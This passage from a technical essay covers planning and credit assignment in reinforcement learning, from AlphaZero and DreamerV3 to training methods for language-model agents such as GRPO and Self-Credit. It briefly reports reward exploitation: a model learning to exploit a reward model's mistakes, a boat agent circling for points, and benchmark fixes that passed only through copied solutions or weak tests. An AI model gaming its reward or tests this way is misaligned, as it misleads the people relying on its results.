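Frequent checking does even more harm when the agent can make mistakes. Suppose that the reward never disappears, but at each check the agent has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to give up. Over 20 steps with a check at each, it finishes only 36% of its attempts, because a single error ends the walk. If it gives up only when a second, independent judgement agrees with the first, it finishes 95%. It is therefore reasonable for an agent to require more evidence to abandon a goal than to adopt it, as Bratman's account does, if its judgement is unreliable and its decision to quit is final.

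An agent also needs a standard for judging its progress. Animals looking for food tend to leave a patch when it yields less than the average they remember for the area. That rule would fail in the corridor, where the agent would leave at once because every step before the last has a negative reward. When rewards are far apart, the agent has to compare its progress with the progress it expected, one of the methods Holton and colleagues suggest people use. Watching only the current goal in this way takes little effort and keeps the agent from noticing temptations, but it can also make the agent miss better options. A person walking down the corridor would probably notice if the reward of 20 disappeared, but might well walk past a newly opened door at S2 with a reward of 30 behind it.

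## Planning with a model of the world

An agent with a map of the corridor can find the best route without having walked it, by predicting where each action leads and comparing the results. An agent's world model is whatever lets it make these predictions, whether a programmer wrote it as rules or a neural network learned it from experience. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that the term remains ambiguous, because people also apply it to programs that generate video and to learned simulators in general. Planning requires a model that predicts the results of the agent's own actions.

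An agent plans by predicting what various sequences of actions would lead to and using those predictions to evaluate the first action of each sequence. It then takes the best first action, observes where it has ended up, and plans again.

### Looking ahead in the corridor

We can write the first two operations as one rule. If the agent looks d steps ahead from state s, its estimate of the state's value is

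V_d(s) = the largest value of r + γ · V_(d−1)(s′) over the available actions

where r and s′ are the reward and the next state that the model predicts. After d steps the agent stops predicting and uses V₀, its estimate of everything that comes later. The simplest planner sets V₀ to zero.

With γ = 0.9 and five steps of lookahead, this planner finds the reward of 20. After discounting and penalties, going right from S0 is worth 9.68, so the agent goes right. With four steps, the planner gets only as far as S4, one step short of the 20, and the four discounted penalties total −3.44. The best plan it can find that starts with a step to the right is to turn back at once, for a total of −1, so it goes left for the reward of 1. It makes the same choice with one, two or three steps, so extending the search from one step to four gives no sign that going right is better. Planning again can't correct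 the choice, because going left ends the attempt. If the agent had started at S1, the same four-step search would have found the 20.

Adding a value estimate at the end of the search fixes this. If the agent estimates that S4 is worth 20, four steps of lookahead again give 9.68. The estimate can be far too low and still work, since any value above about 6.8 makes going right better than taking the 1. A deeper search can also make up for poor estimates. The coin-tosser's values from earlier sections are less than 0.1 for S1 and 10 for S4. An agent that relies on these values goes left if it looks one step ahead, but right if it looks four steps ahead.

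Looking ahead takes a lot of computation when there are many actions to choose from. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.5 million sequences of four moves and nearly 3 quadrillion sequences of ten. A chess program therefore needs good estimates of how strong a position is and a way to identify moves it can ignore.

### Learning from the final result of a game

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2018) learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It was given the rules, which served as a perfect model of each game. Its reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no reward for capturing pieces or holding territory.

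A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The search then follows one line of play at a time, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, that have done well so far in the search, or that the search has rarely tried. At the end of each line, the network estimates the result, and the program includes this estimate in the running average for every move along the line. After several hundred lines, the program usually plays the move it has explored most.

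Training uses the search to improve the network. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the alternatives lose and spends 75% of its lines on that move. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 75%. It also pushes the network's estimate for every position towards the result of the game the position came from. The next search starts from better probabilities and estimates, so it finds better moves. This is a form of policy iteration in which the search improves the policy.

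The designer supplies only one reward per game, but the network gets a training target for its move in every position. Search and learned values therefore replace intermediate rewards. Because the designer doesn't specify which positions are good, the program has no intermediate reward to pursue at the expense of winning.

Board games suit this method unusually well, however, for two reasons that don't apply to an agent in a long corridor. Every game ends with a result, so the program never has to search for its first reward. An opponent of equal strength also keeps the chance of winning near a half, where each result gives close to one bit of information, the maximum for a win or a loss.

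MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), uses AlphaZero's search but replaces the known rules with a learned model. It turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and learns how each action changes that state. The model is trained only to predict rewards, values and the moves the search will choose, so it doesn't have to predict what the board will look like and can ignore anything that doesn't matter for planning. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in the board games and set a new record across the Atari games.

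### Diamonds in Minecraft

DreamerV3 is often cited as an agent that learned a very long task by itself. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reported that DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-made course of easier tasks. A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron and dig deep underground. This takes experts 20 to 30 minutes, according to Scientific American (2025).

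DreamerV3 trains three networks at the same time: a world model, a critic and an actor. The world model compresses what the agent sees and predicts the next compressed state, the reward and whether the attempt will continue. The critic estimates future reward, and the actor chooses actions. The actor and critic learn from experience simulated by the world model. Each simulation starts from a recorded moment and runs for about 15 steps, with the critic's estimate used for the rewards after that.

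The game runs at 20 steps per second, so each imagined stretch covers less than a second. The agent therefore depends almost entirely on the critic to account for later rewards, and the critic discounts them steeply. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, a reward 17 seconds away has 37% of its full weight. A diamond 20 minutes away has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻³², which is effectively zero, so if the diamond had been the only reward, the agent would have had no reason to pick up its first log.

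DreamerV3 also received rewards on the way to the diamond. Hafner and colleagues gave the agent 1 point for each of 12 items. The first are logs, planks and sticks, then come three successively better pickaxes and the materials and tools for making them, and the last is the diamond. They call these rewards sparse, which is fair for 12 points in up to 36,000 steps, but 11 of the 12 are intermediate. DreamerV3 is therefore not evidence that an agent can reach a distant goal without intermediate rewards.

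The scheme avoids the fault that made the boat circle the lagoon. The agent gets a point for each item only once per attempt, so it can't keep gaining reward by collecting logs, although it still has to learn to gather several when a tool requires them. It also loses 0.01 of reward for each heart of health lost and gains 0.01 for each heart restored. This works much like a potential, since getting hurt and then healing gives no net reward.

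All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but at the end of training they collected one in only 0.4% of attempts. Three other algorithms, including PPO, had the same rewards and never found a diamond. They averaged between 5.1 and 7.1 points, against 9.1 for DreamerV3. The algorithms differ in more than the world model, but a separate experiment on 14 tasks suggests that the model mattered a great deal. DreamerV3 learns partly by reconstructing what it sees, so it can learn from every frame, with or without a reward. In the experiment, it did much worse when the team removed this source of learning than when they stopped rewards and values from shaping the same network.

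Its successor, Dreamer 4, relied on more intermediate guidance. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never let it practise in the real game. They marked 20 tasks in the recordings, each with a reward for completion, and trained the agent on them inside its world model. In the test, a fixed list of prompts led it from one task to the next. In 1,000 one-hour attempts, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron one 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. The diamond figure isn't comparable with its predecessor's, because Dreamer 4 had twice as long but had to use a mouse and keyboard, while its predecessor could craft an item with a single command. The team lists automatically discovering goals that break up long tasks as future work.

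### Planning in training and planning in action

AlphaZero searches before every move, whereas DreamerV3 plays without searching because it has already used its model to train the actor. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick et al., 2021) compares these two uses of planning in MuZero. In its experiments, planning helped mostly during training, where it gave the policy better targets and better experience to learn from. A shallow search was usually as good as an elaborate one, except on the tasks that required the most reasoning.

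DreamerV3's results fit that finding. Training can store the results of planning in a policy, which then acts well without looking ahead, but only in situations similar to those in training. An agent facing a new task has no stored plan, and later experiments have found large gains in such cases from searching at decision time.

### What a versatile agent must know

An agent with one fixed goal may not need a world model. It can win at noughts and crosses with a table of moves, or get down the corridor by following correct Q-values. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent does need one if it has to reach many different goals that each take several steps.

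The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, the transition probabilities don't change over time, and every state can be reached from every other. (The corridor qualifies only if each exit leads back to S0.) The agent receives a goal, such as "reach the kitchen, then the hall" or "do either this or that". A goal's depth is the number of subgoals the agent must reach in order. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

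Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can observe what the agent does when given different goals can then calculate an estimate of P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When P = 0.5, the error in the estimate of P is at most 0.105 for an agent with a failure rate of δ = 10% and goals of depth n = 51. Increasing the depth to 201 halves this bound. An agent with a failure rate of 90% would need to handle goals of depth 451 to give a bound of 0.105.

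The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability, and that the agent will press it 100 times. The agent can aim for the door to open at most r times or more than r times. A capable agent pursues the more likely outcome, so its actions reveal which one that is. When r is 0, it bets that the door will open more than r times. As we raise r, it eventually switches to the other bet, and if it switches at 30, the door must open about 30% of the time. An agent that makes mistakes may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. We can recover the whole model from the agent's choices by repeating this for every state and action.

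This method fails with an agent that pursues only goals it can reach in a single step. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, so it would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.49. Richens and colleagues proved that even if the agent always chooses perfectly, its choices put no useful limit on any of the probabilities.

They also tested the method on agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, each agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank with n at about the rate in the formula. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, and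 shows that less versatile agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

The environment in the theorem has no rewards. To reach many kinds of distant goals, the agent needs to know what its actions lead to, and it can learn this from rewards, observation or text. The theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The bound is also weak for rare events. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error limit for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.007, seven times the probability itself. An agent could therefore be very good at reaching its goals and still have a very inaccurate estimate of the probability of a rare disaster.

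A language model that works on a computer doesn't meet all the theorem's conditions. It can take actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email, and it rarely sees the whole state. If such a model became dependable on long and varied goals, the theorem would still give us good reason to expect an accurate world model inside it. The theorem doesn't show whether today's models are that dependable. The bandit and grid-world experiments also showed that a language model can have the right information and fail to act on it.

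### Step-by-step reasoning as greedy choice

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models fail at long tasks because of how they choose each step. On this account, a model that reasons step by step scores each possible next step by how plausible it looks and takes the highest-scoring one. The paper proves three propositions about agents that choose this way.

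Suppose the score ranks one action above another in some state. The first proposition is that there is then a deterministic environment in which the agent earns nothing, while the best route earns an arbitrarily large reward. To prove this, it is enough to put the large reward behind the action the agent rejects.

The second proposition extends this to beam search, which keeps several of the best-scoring partial routes instead of one. A beam of three routes can be trapped with four doors, and a wider beam with more. Three of the four doors look attractive but lead nowhere. At the first step, the search keeps those three and drops the fourth, which looks dull but leads to the treasure, before exploring what lies behind it.

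In the third proposition, the agent simulates the result of each action and compares the actual rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that in some environments, looking ahead one step this way finds the best route, while agents that rely on local scores get no reward.

These results are correct, but they show only that a score which ignores the future can be arbitrarily bad. Whether language models use such a score is a question for experiments, so the results prove less than the contrast between reasoning and planning suggests. Each proof uses an environment designed around the flaw in the score, and greedy choice would be optimal if the score were the true Q-value. Lookahead also fails in environments of this kind, because we can always put the reward one step beyond the end of the search, as in the corridor with a four-step planner.

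The main experiments used questions whose answers require following links in a network of facts, for example from a film to its director and from the director to a birthplace. Each question came with a section of the network guaranteed to contain a route to the answer. The model therefore had the facts it needed, and any failure had to come from how it chose which links to follow. To measure short-sightedness, the team planted traps, first steps that scored well but led to worse regions of the network. Most of this diagnosis used LLaMA 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

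The team also built a planner called FLARE. A language model proposes a few promising actions, and FLARE explores sequences of three steps by default. It picks the branch to explore next by the score

Q(s, a) + c · √( log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1) )

Here Q is the average result of the simulated routes through action a, N(s) counts the visits to the state, and N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the action. The second term favours actions the search has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly. The language model evaluates complete routes by comparing them with one another, and FLARE passes these evaluations back to the first step. FLARE takes only that step before planning again.

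| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of the first error | Recovered after it | Correct answers, CWQ questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The last column shows average results on CWQ, the lowest-scoring of the three sets, across four models and two agent programs. Beam search gave more correct answers than choosing one step at a time, even though it began with a trap more often. The first step mattered most, since all the methods did about equally well when the team forced them to begin correctly, and all failed when forced to begin with a trap.

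### When the reasoning itself looks ahead

FLARE helped both small and large models. With one of the two agent programs, it raised LLaMA 8B's score on the CWQ questions from 46.9% to 58.1%, about the same as the 58.2% that OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored without FLARE. With FLARE, GPT-4o scored 73.6%. But all four models date from before companies trained models to reason at length before acting, so we can't tell from these figures how much FLARE would add to a newer model.

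A more serious difficulty is that written reasoning can contain lookahead. A model that writes "if I leave without the key, I'll have to come back for it" has predicted a result and used it to choose its first action. It can do this even though it produces text one word at a time, because it can write out several futures before committing to one. Wang and colleagues' definition of reasoning leaves this case out, although one of their tests includes it.

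That test used ALFWorld, where an agent carries out household tasks through text commands. ReAct, a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A model trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without a search program. Wang and colleagues credit this model with partial lookahead. The 0.4-point gap gives little support to their claim that better reasoning can't produce coherent long-term behaviour. It fits better with the idea that training can teach a model to do much of the search in its own text.

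An external search still has advantages. It always compares the alternatives, while a model may write down one plan and follow it. It also acts on the result of the comparison, which a language model doesn't always do. The disadvantage is that FLARE has to generate and judge many routes that it will never take. When the team removed the step that limits the search to promising actions, FLARE needed about three times as much text to reach the same accuracy. Most of FLARE's remaining errors came from exploring too little, going round in loops or stopping before it had an answer.

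### How planning goes wrong

The knowledge graph gave FLARE a perfect model, but most agents have to plan with one that has errors, and small errors add up. If each predicted step has a 95% chance of being right, a prediction of five steps is right 77% of the time and one of 50 steps only 8% of the time. Planning again after every step limits the harm, because each new plan starts from the agent's actual position, but the first choice still depends on the whole prediction.

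Dreamer 4 faced this problem in generated video, where slight faults in one frame spoil the next. It changed what the network predicts at each step and added a little noise to earlier frames during generation, so that faults in those frames would do less damage to later ones. People then tried 16 tasks, such as building a wall, inside several models of Minecraft. They completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the best rival, Oasis. After a player had placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled in a large structure that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model has flaws too, since its memory covers only 9.6 seconds and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

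A planner makes such mistakes worse because it looks for the plan with the best predicted result, and a plan can look good because the model is wrong about it. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all worth 0, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will seem to be worth about 2.5, or about 3.2 if the planner compares 1,000 plans. A more thorough search therefore finds larger errors as well as better plans.

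If the agent's model of the corridor wrongly predicts a reward of 30 for turning back at S1, that plan seems to be worth 26, far more than the true best of 9.68. The agent therefore steps right, turns back and ends with −1. If it learns from its own experience, it corrects the model and makes this mistake only once. An error that makes an option look worse than it is can last forever. For example, if the model wrongly predicts a dead end at S3, the agent never goes there and so never discovers the error.

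Dreamer 4 learned from recordings, so it couldn't correct either kind of error by trying actions in the game. To limit these errors, its team trained the world model on ordinary stretches of play, because a selection rich in successes would have made its predictions too optimistic. They also penalised the agent for straying far from the human players' behaviour, since the model had little basis for predicting what would happen if the agent did.

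Planning also can't find a reward that the model was never trained on. If the model predicts zero reward everywhere, every plan scores the same. In the Atari game *Pitfall*, where Go-Explore scored thousands of points, MuZero and DreamerV3 both scored 0 after 200 million frames. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, MuZero scored 0 and DreamerV3 scored 1,852. An agent with a learned model therefore still has to explore, or needs rewards close enough together that each one leads it to the next, as the rewards for the 12 items did in Minecraft.

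The alternative is to tell the agent what counts as success. AlphaZero could recognise checkmate from the rules before it had won a game. The language model in the grid world fetched a key because its instructions explained what keys and doors do. An agent given its goal in this way can plan a route to a place it has never been, provided its model of what lies in between is accurate.

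## Language-model agents on long tasks

A language-model agent usually gets its goal in words, so it has some information about what counts as success before it first succeeds. But in training, its only reward is usually a 1 or a 0 from a program that checks the finished task, perhaps after dozens of commands or web searches. If this final reward is enough to train the agent, nobody has to judge the steps in between.

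### Training on the final score

The standard method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares the reward R for each attempt with the rewards for the whole group:

A = (R − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes every token in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, in proportion to the size of A. A cap on each update and a penalty for drifting from the original model keep the changes small. PPO, by contrast, usually needs a second network to estimate values, which may be as large as the language model itself.

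If one of eight attempts succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so every step of the successful attempt gets +2.65 and every step of the other seven gets −0.38.

| Successes out of 8 | A for each success | A for each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success has a much larger effect than a routine one. But if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing.

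This is a crude way to assign credit. If an agent makes 39 good moves and then a fatal one, all 40 get −0.38, while a pointless detour in the successful attempt gets +2.65. Some of these errors cancel out when attempts overlap. Suppose all eight attempts start in the same state, and the successful one and three of the failures begin with the same action. That action gets 2.65 − 3 × 0.38 = 1.51 in total, while the action that began the other four failures gets −1.51. An action that all eight attempts share gets zero. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, cites a study which found that GRPO implicitly assigns credit to steps in this way, although people usually describe it as a pure outcome method.

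GRPO would do badly in the corridor. Suppose that eight attempts all miss the reward of 20. Four go left at once for the reward of 1, two turn back at S1, one at S2 and one at S3. Without discounting, the four that went left at once get an advantage of +0.92 and the one that got furthest gets −1.76, so the model learns to take the reward of 1. If the only reward were a 1 for reaching the far end, all eight would score zero and the model would learn nothing, which is still better than learning the wrong behaviour. Pass-or-fail scoring removes the small rewards and penalties along the way, but the agent still has to succeed sometimes in order to learn.

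Pretraining makes some successes likely. ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text commands, allows up to 50 steps per attempt. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that before any reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 completes 14.8% of these tasks and the 1.5-billion-parameter version completes 4.1%. If every task were equally hard, a group of eight attempts would include at least one success 72% of the time for the larger model and 28% of the time for the smaller one. With a success rate of one in a million, about one group in 125,000 would include a success. GRPO raised the two models' success rates to 77.6% and 72.8% with no reward before the end of an attempt.

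### Step rewards for written reasoning

Much of the early evidence on step rewards came from mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared two kinds of reward model, a network trained to score solutions. One learned only from whether the final answer was right, and the other from human judgements of each step. The reward model trained on steps was significantly better, but it required 800,000 human labels. Lightman and colleagues used these models to pick the best of many finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Their result is therefore good evidence that step labels improve reward models, but only indirect evidence about which rewards a model needs when learning to write solutions.

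DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 (2025) mainly on whether its final answers were correct. The model learned to reason at length and check its own work without being rewarded for either. The team had also tried reward models that scored each step, but reported that steps were hard to define and to check, and that the model being trained could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Step rewards were therefore unnecessary for a well-pretrained model working on problems with checkable answers.

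Outcome checks can also be unreliable. Chen and colleagues describe an audit of SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix faults in real software. For 33% of the fixes that passed, the problem report or its comments contained the solution. Another 31% passed only because the tests were too weak. Excluding these fixes cut one leading system's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. An agent trained on such tests would be rewarded for wrong or copied fixes.

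Human step labels are even less practical for agents that use tools, because each new task would need its own labels. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to calculate each step's credit from the final scores. Several methods from 2026 do this, and they differ in what they use to distinguish useful steps from useless ones.

### Credit in hindsight

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses the model itself to assign credit to its actions once the outcome is known. After a successful attempt, the method adds the outcome to the model's input and recalculates the probability the model assigns to each action. An action whose probability is above the attempt's average gets extra credit on top of the ordinary GRPO score. The method ignores negative hindsight signals in successful attempts, so hindsight never reduces the credit for their actions. The extra calculation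 took about 8% of the training time, since the model only has to score text it has already written.

On ALFWorld, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 77.6% with GRPO to 91.4%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description, it raised the success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% and cut the average attempt from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. But GiGPO, an earlier method that compares different actions taken from the same state, had already reached 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop.

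Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, showed that the model's opinion isn't needed if each action always leads to the same next state and the chance of success depends only on the current state. By Bayes' rule,

P(action | success) / P(action) = P(success | next state) / P(success | current state)

The left side measures how much more common the action is among successful attempts than among all attempts. The right side depends only on the probability of success from each state. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, so the credit for a step is the change in the log probability of success.

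In the corridor, success means reaching the 20. An agent that chooses each move by coin toss has a 1 in 32 chance of success from S0. The chance doubles with each step to the right, so each of those steps gets a credit of ln 2, or 0.69. Turning back reduces the chance to zero. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the method treats any chance below 1% as 1%, which gives going left at S0 a credit of −1.14. The steps that lead to the 20 get positive credit without the designer judging any of them.

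To estimate the chance of success from each state, Zhu and colleagues merge identical states from a group of eight attempts into one graph and pass the final results back along it. A rival method, GraphGPO, uses a similar graph but scores each move by the length of the shortest known route from there to success. This can mislead because GraphGPO treats two states that are both three steps from the goal as equally good, even if attempts succeed nine times out of ten from one and once out of ten from the other. When Zhu's team changed their own method to consider only the best route, its success rate on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%.

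### Milestones and traps

Another way to use the same records is to look for states that successful attempts have in common. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a state as a possible milestone if at least one successful attempt passed through it. A possible trap is a state that appears only in failed attempts and either recurs across several of them or is one the agent keeps returning to. The agent then gains credit for moving towards milestones and loses credit for moving towards traps.

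A successful attempt also passes through states that have nothing to do with its success. Qian and colleagues therefore weight each milestone by several measures, including how far the success rate of the attempts that visited it exceeds the group's average. They also check whether the move into it brought the agent closer to the goal, and whether that move led to better results than other moves from the same state.

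These checks proved essential. The next table gives success rates for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The same team reran GraphGPO for comparison. The ALFWorld tasks were of a kind not used in training.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Adding milestones and traps with equal weights | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Weighting them by reliability | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Weighting them and checking each move | 94.6% | 78.6% |

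The agent performed slightly worse with unweighted milestones than with none. A designer who lists plausible milestones by hand could make the same mistake and would have no record of attempts to correct it.

Qian and colleagues also acknowledge that their method, unlike potential-based shaping, doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. It gives credit when an agent approaches a milestone but takes none away when the agent retreats, so in principle the agent could earn credit for the same approach twice. The final reward still contributes to every update, which limits the incentive to go back and forth.

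### Letting the model credit itself

Merging identical states works well in ALFWorld and WebShop, where about 74% of the recorded moves start from a state that several attempts share. In open-ended research, attempts quickly diverge, and the record may grow too long for the model to read. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the summaries that an agent must already write when this happens. In them, the model cites the earlier turns that produced important evidence, and if the attempt succeeds, those turns get extra credit.

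A model that assigns its own credit could cite every turn or choose turns arbitrarily, so the method compares citations across the group of attempts. If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite similar turns, those turns get even more credit. If both successful and failed attempts cite them, the method removes the extra credit. If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite them, they get a heavier penalty.

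Yin and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp-Plus, where agents answer difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Qwen3 32B answered 10.8% of the questions before training, 33.3% after GRPO and 47.0% after training with Self-Credit. The best rival method reached 41.4%. The comparison across attempts mattered, because without the heavier penalty for failures the score fell to 34.9%, below the 36.9% from training with summaries and no step credit. The test had only 83 questions, so Self-Credit's lead over the best rival, averaged over three runs, was fewer than five questions.

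*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* relies more directly on the model's judgement. Before each action, the model writes a short assessment of how the attempt is going, and training converts it into a reward of 0.1, 0 or −0.1. This produces a signal even when every attempt fails, but the signal may be worthless. Suppose eight attempts fail and only one of them contains a positive assessment, and just one. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a real success would get alongside seven failures.

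The team guards against this by not using the assessments as rewards for the first 40 training steps, phasing them in over the next 10, and withdrawing them between steps 70 and 80 so that the agent finishes training on the real reward. On ALFWorld, Qwen3 4B reached 86.7% with GRPO, 91.4% when it also wrote assessments before acting, and 96.9% when the assessments also served as rewards. On WebShop the figures were 71.9%, 77.3% and 78.1%, so nearly all the improvement there came from writing the assessments.

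### How much the gains are worth

The next table compares the three approaches with GRPO and with the best earlier result listed in the same paper.

| Approach | Model | Task | GRPO | Best earlier result | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight, judged by the model | Qwen2.5 7B | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Hindsight, judged by the model | Qwen2.5 7B | WebShop | 66.1% | 72.8% | 73.8% |
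| Hindsight, from merged attempts | Qwen2.5 7B | ALFWorld | 73.4% | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Hindsight, from merged attempts | Qwen2.5 7B | WebShop | 75.4% | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| Milestones and traps | Qwen2.5 1.5B | ALFWorld | 77.9% | 92.7% | 94.6% |
| Milestones and traps | Qwen2.5 1.5B | WebShop | 71.4% | 78.7% | 78.6% |
| Self-assigned credit | Qwen3 32B | BrowseComp-Plus | 33.3% | 41.4% | 47.0% |
| Self-assigned credit | Gemma 4 E4B | GAIA | 34.3% | 34.3% | 39.2% |

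Every method beats GRPO by a clear margin, but most beat the best earlier method by only a little. Comparisons between papers are unreliable because the results for GRPO vary so much. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, three of these papers report GRPO success rates on WebShop of 56.8%, 64.1% and 71.4%. With the larger model, Zhu and colleagues got 75.4% from plain GRPO, more than the 73.8% reported for the method that judges actions in hindsight. Some of the reported gains may therefore come from better tuning rather than better credit assignment.

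Step credit can also do harm. Yin and colleagues trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small model that Google released in 2026, on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and tools. GRPO raised the model's score from 23.4% to 34.3%, while GiGPO, which did well on household tasks, lowered it to 13.3%. Two other methods designed for long records also did worse than GRPO, and only Self-Credit did better. GiGPO depends on finding the same state in several attempts, which is much easier in a simulated kitchen than on the open web.

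The best kind of reward may depend on the model's size. Chen and colleagues studied tool-using agents, varying the rewards, model size, data, algorithm and stability of the environment. Smaller models benefited from rewards introduced in stages and from extra exploration, while larger ones learned faster from simpler dense rewards. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that strong models can do without dense rewards. The self-assessment experiments partly support a link with model size. On ALFWorld, the full method added 17.1 points to GRPO's score for Qwen3 1.7B and 10.2 for Qwen3 4B, but the larger model had less room to improve.

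### When every attempt fails

Calculating credit from outcomes doesn't help much if all the outcomes are failures. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this by starting the model near the end of a recorded success, as in Go-Explore's second stage. Each time the model succeeds reliably, they move its starting point back a few steps. They still reward it only for finishing the task.

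The method also assigns credit separately to earlier and later actions. From the current starting point, the model makes several short runs, then tries several times to finish from where each one ended. Suppose three out of four attempts succeed from the end of one run and one out of four from the end of another. The average success rate is 0.5, so the steps in the first run get +0.25 and those in the second get −0.25. Actions after the short run get credit by comparison with other attempts to finish from the same place. An early action therefore gets credit for leading to a state from which the model can already finish the task, even if one particular attempt fails.

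Once the model can solve most training tasks from their original starting points, a further stage trains it from states it reaches by itself, because otherwise it would be competent only near the recorded routes. The final success rates were 90.1% on ALFWorld and 80.2% on WebShop for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and 96.1% and 82.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version. These rates are about as good as those of the step-credit methods. The reported spread comes from repeated tests of a single trained model, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

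Du and colleagues' method requires a successful example of each training task and an environment that can start partway through the task. These are easy to provide in a simulated shop but harder with a live website or a customer. Where both are available, a designer can avoid writing intermediate rewards, even for tasks that the untrained model never completes.

### Do language models explore too little?

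A model has to try different approaches before any training method can distinguish good ones from bad. The bandit experiments of Schmied and colleagues (2025) suggest that language models are poor at this. The models settled on an option that had given high rewards early and left many others untried. They also often failed to act on their own correct reasoning. The smallest of the three Gemma2 models, with 2 billion parameters, tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its input, even when that action gave low rewards. The largest, with 27 billion, mostly avoided this but was still greedy.

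Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning made them explore more and narrowed the gap between knowing what to do and doing it. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that language models trained on bandit problems scored better than untrained ones but were more likely to stop exploring too early and get stuck with a bad option. The two results are compatible because training favours whatever raises the average score, and on many bandit problems an agent that explores briefly and then commits to one option does well on average, even if it occasionally does very badly.

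Similarly, in Yin and colleagues' search tasks, Qwen3 8B trained with GiGPO averaged only 6.7 turns per question, compared with 10.8 after GRPO, and opened none of the documents known to be needed for the answers. The GRPO-trained model opened at least one such document for 25% of the questions. Searching for longer was not enough to fix this. ECHO, a rival method that chooses which past turns to keep in the model's record, used 62.6 turns and answered 32.1% of questions correctly, while Self-Credit used 37.9 and answered 40.6% correctly. Without Self-Credit's penalty for repeated failures, the model searched excessively and didn't commit to an answer.

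Gemma2 dates from 2024, so we can't infer from the bandit results how greedy the strongest models of 2026 are. Those models have had far more reinforcement learning, which could have made them better at exploring or greedier.

### The longest tasks agents can do

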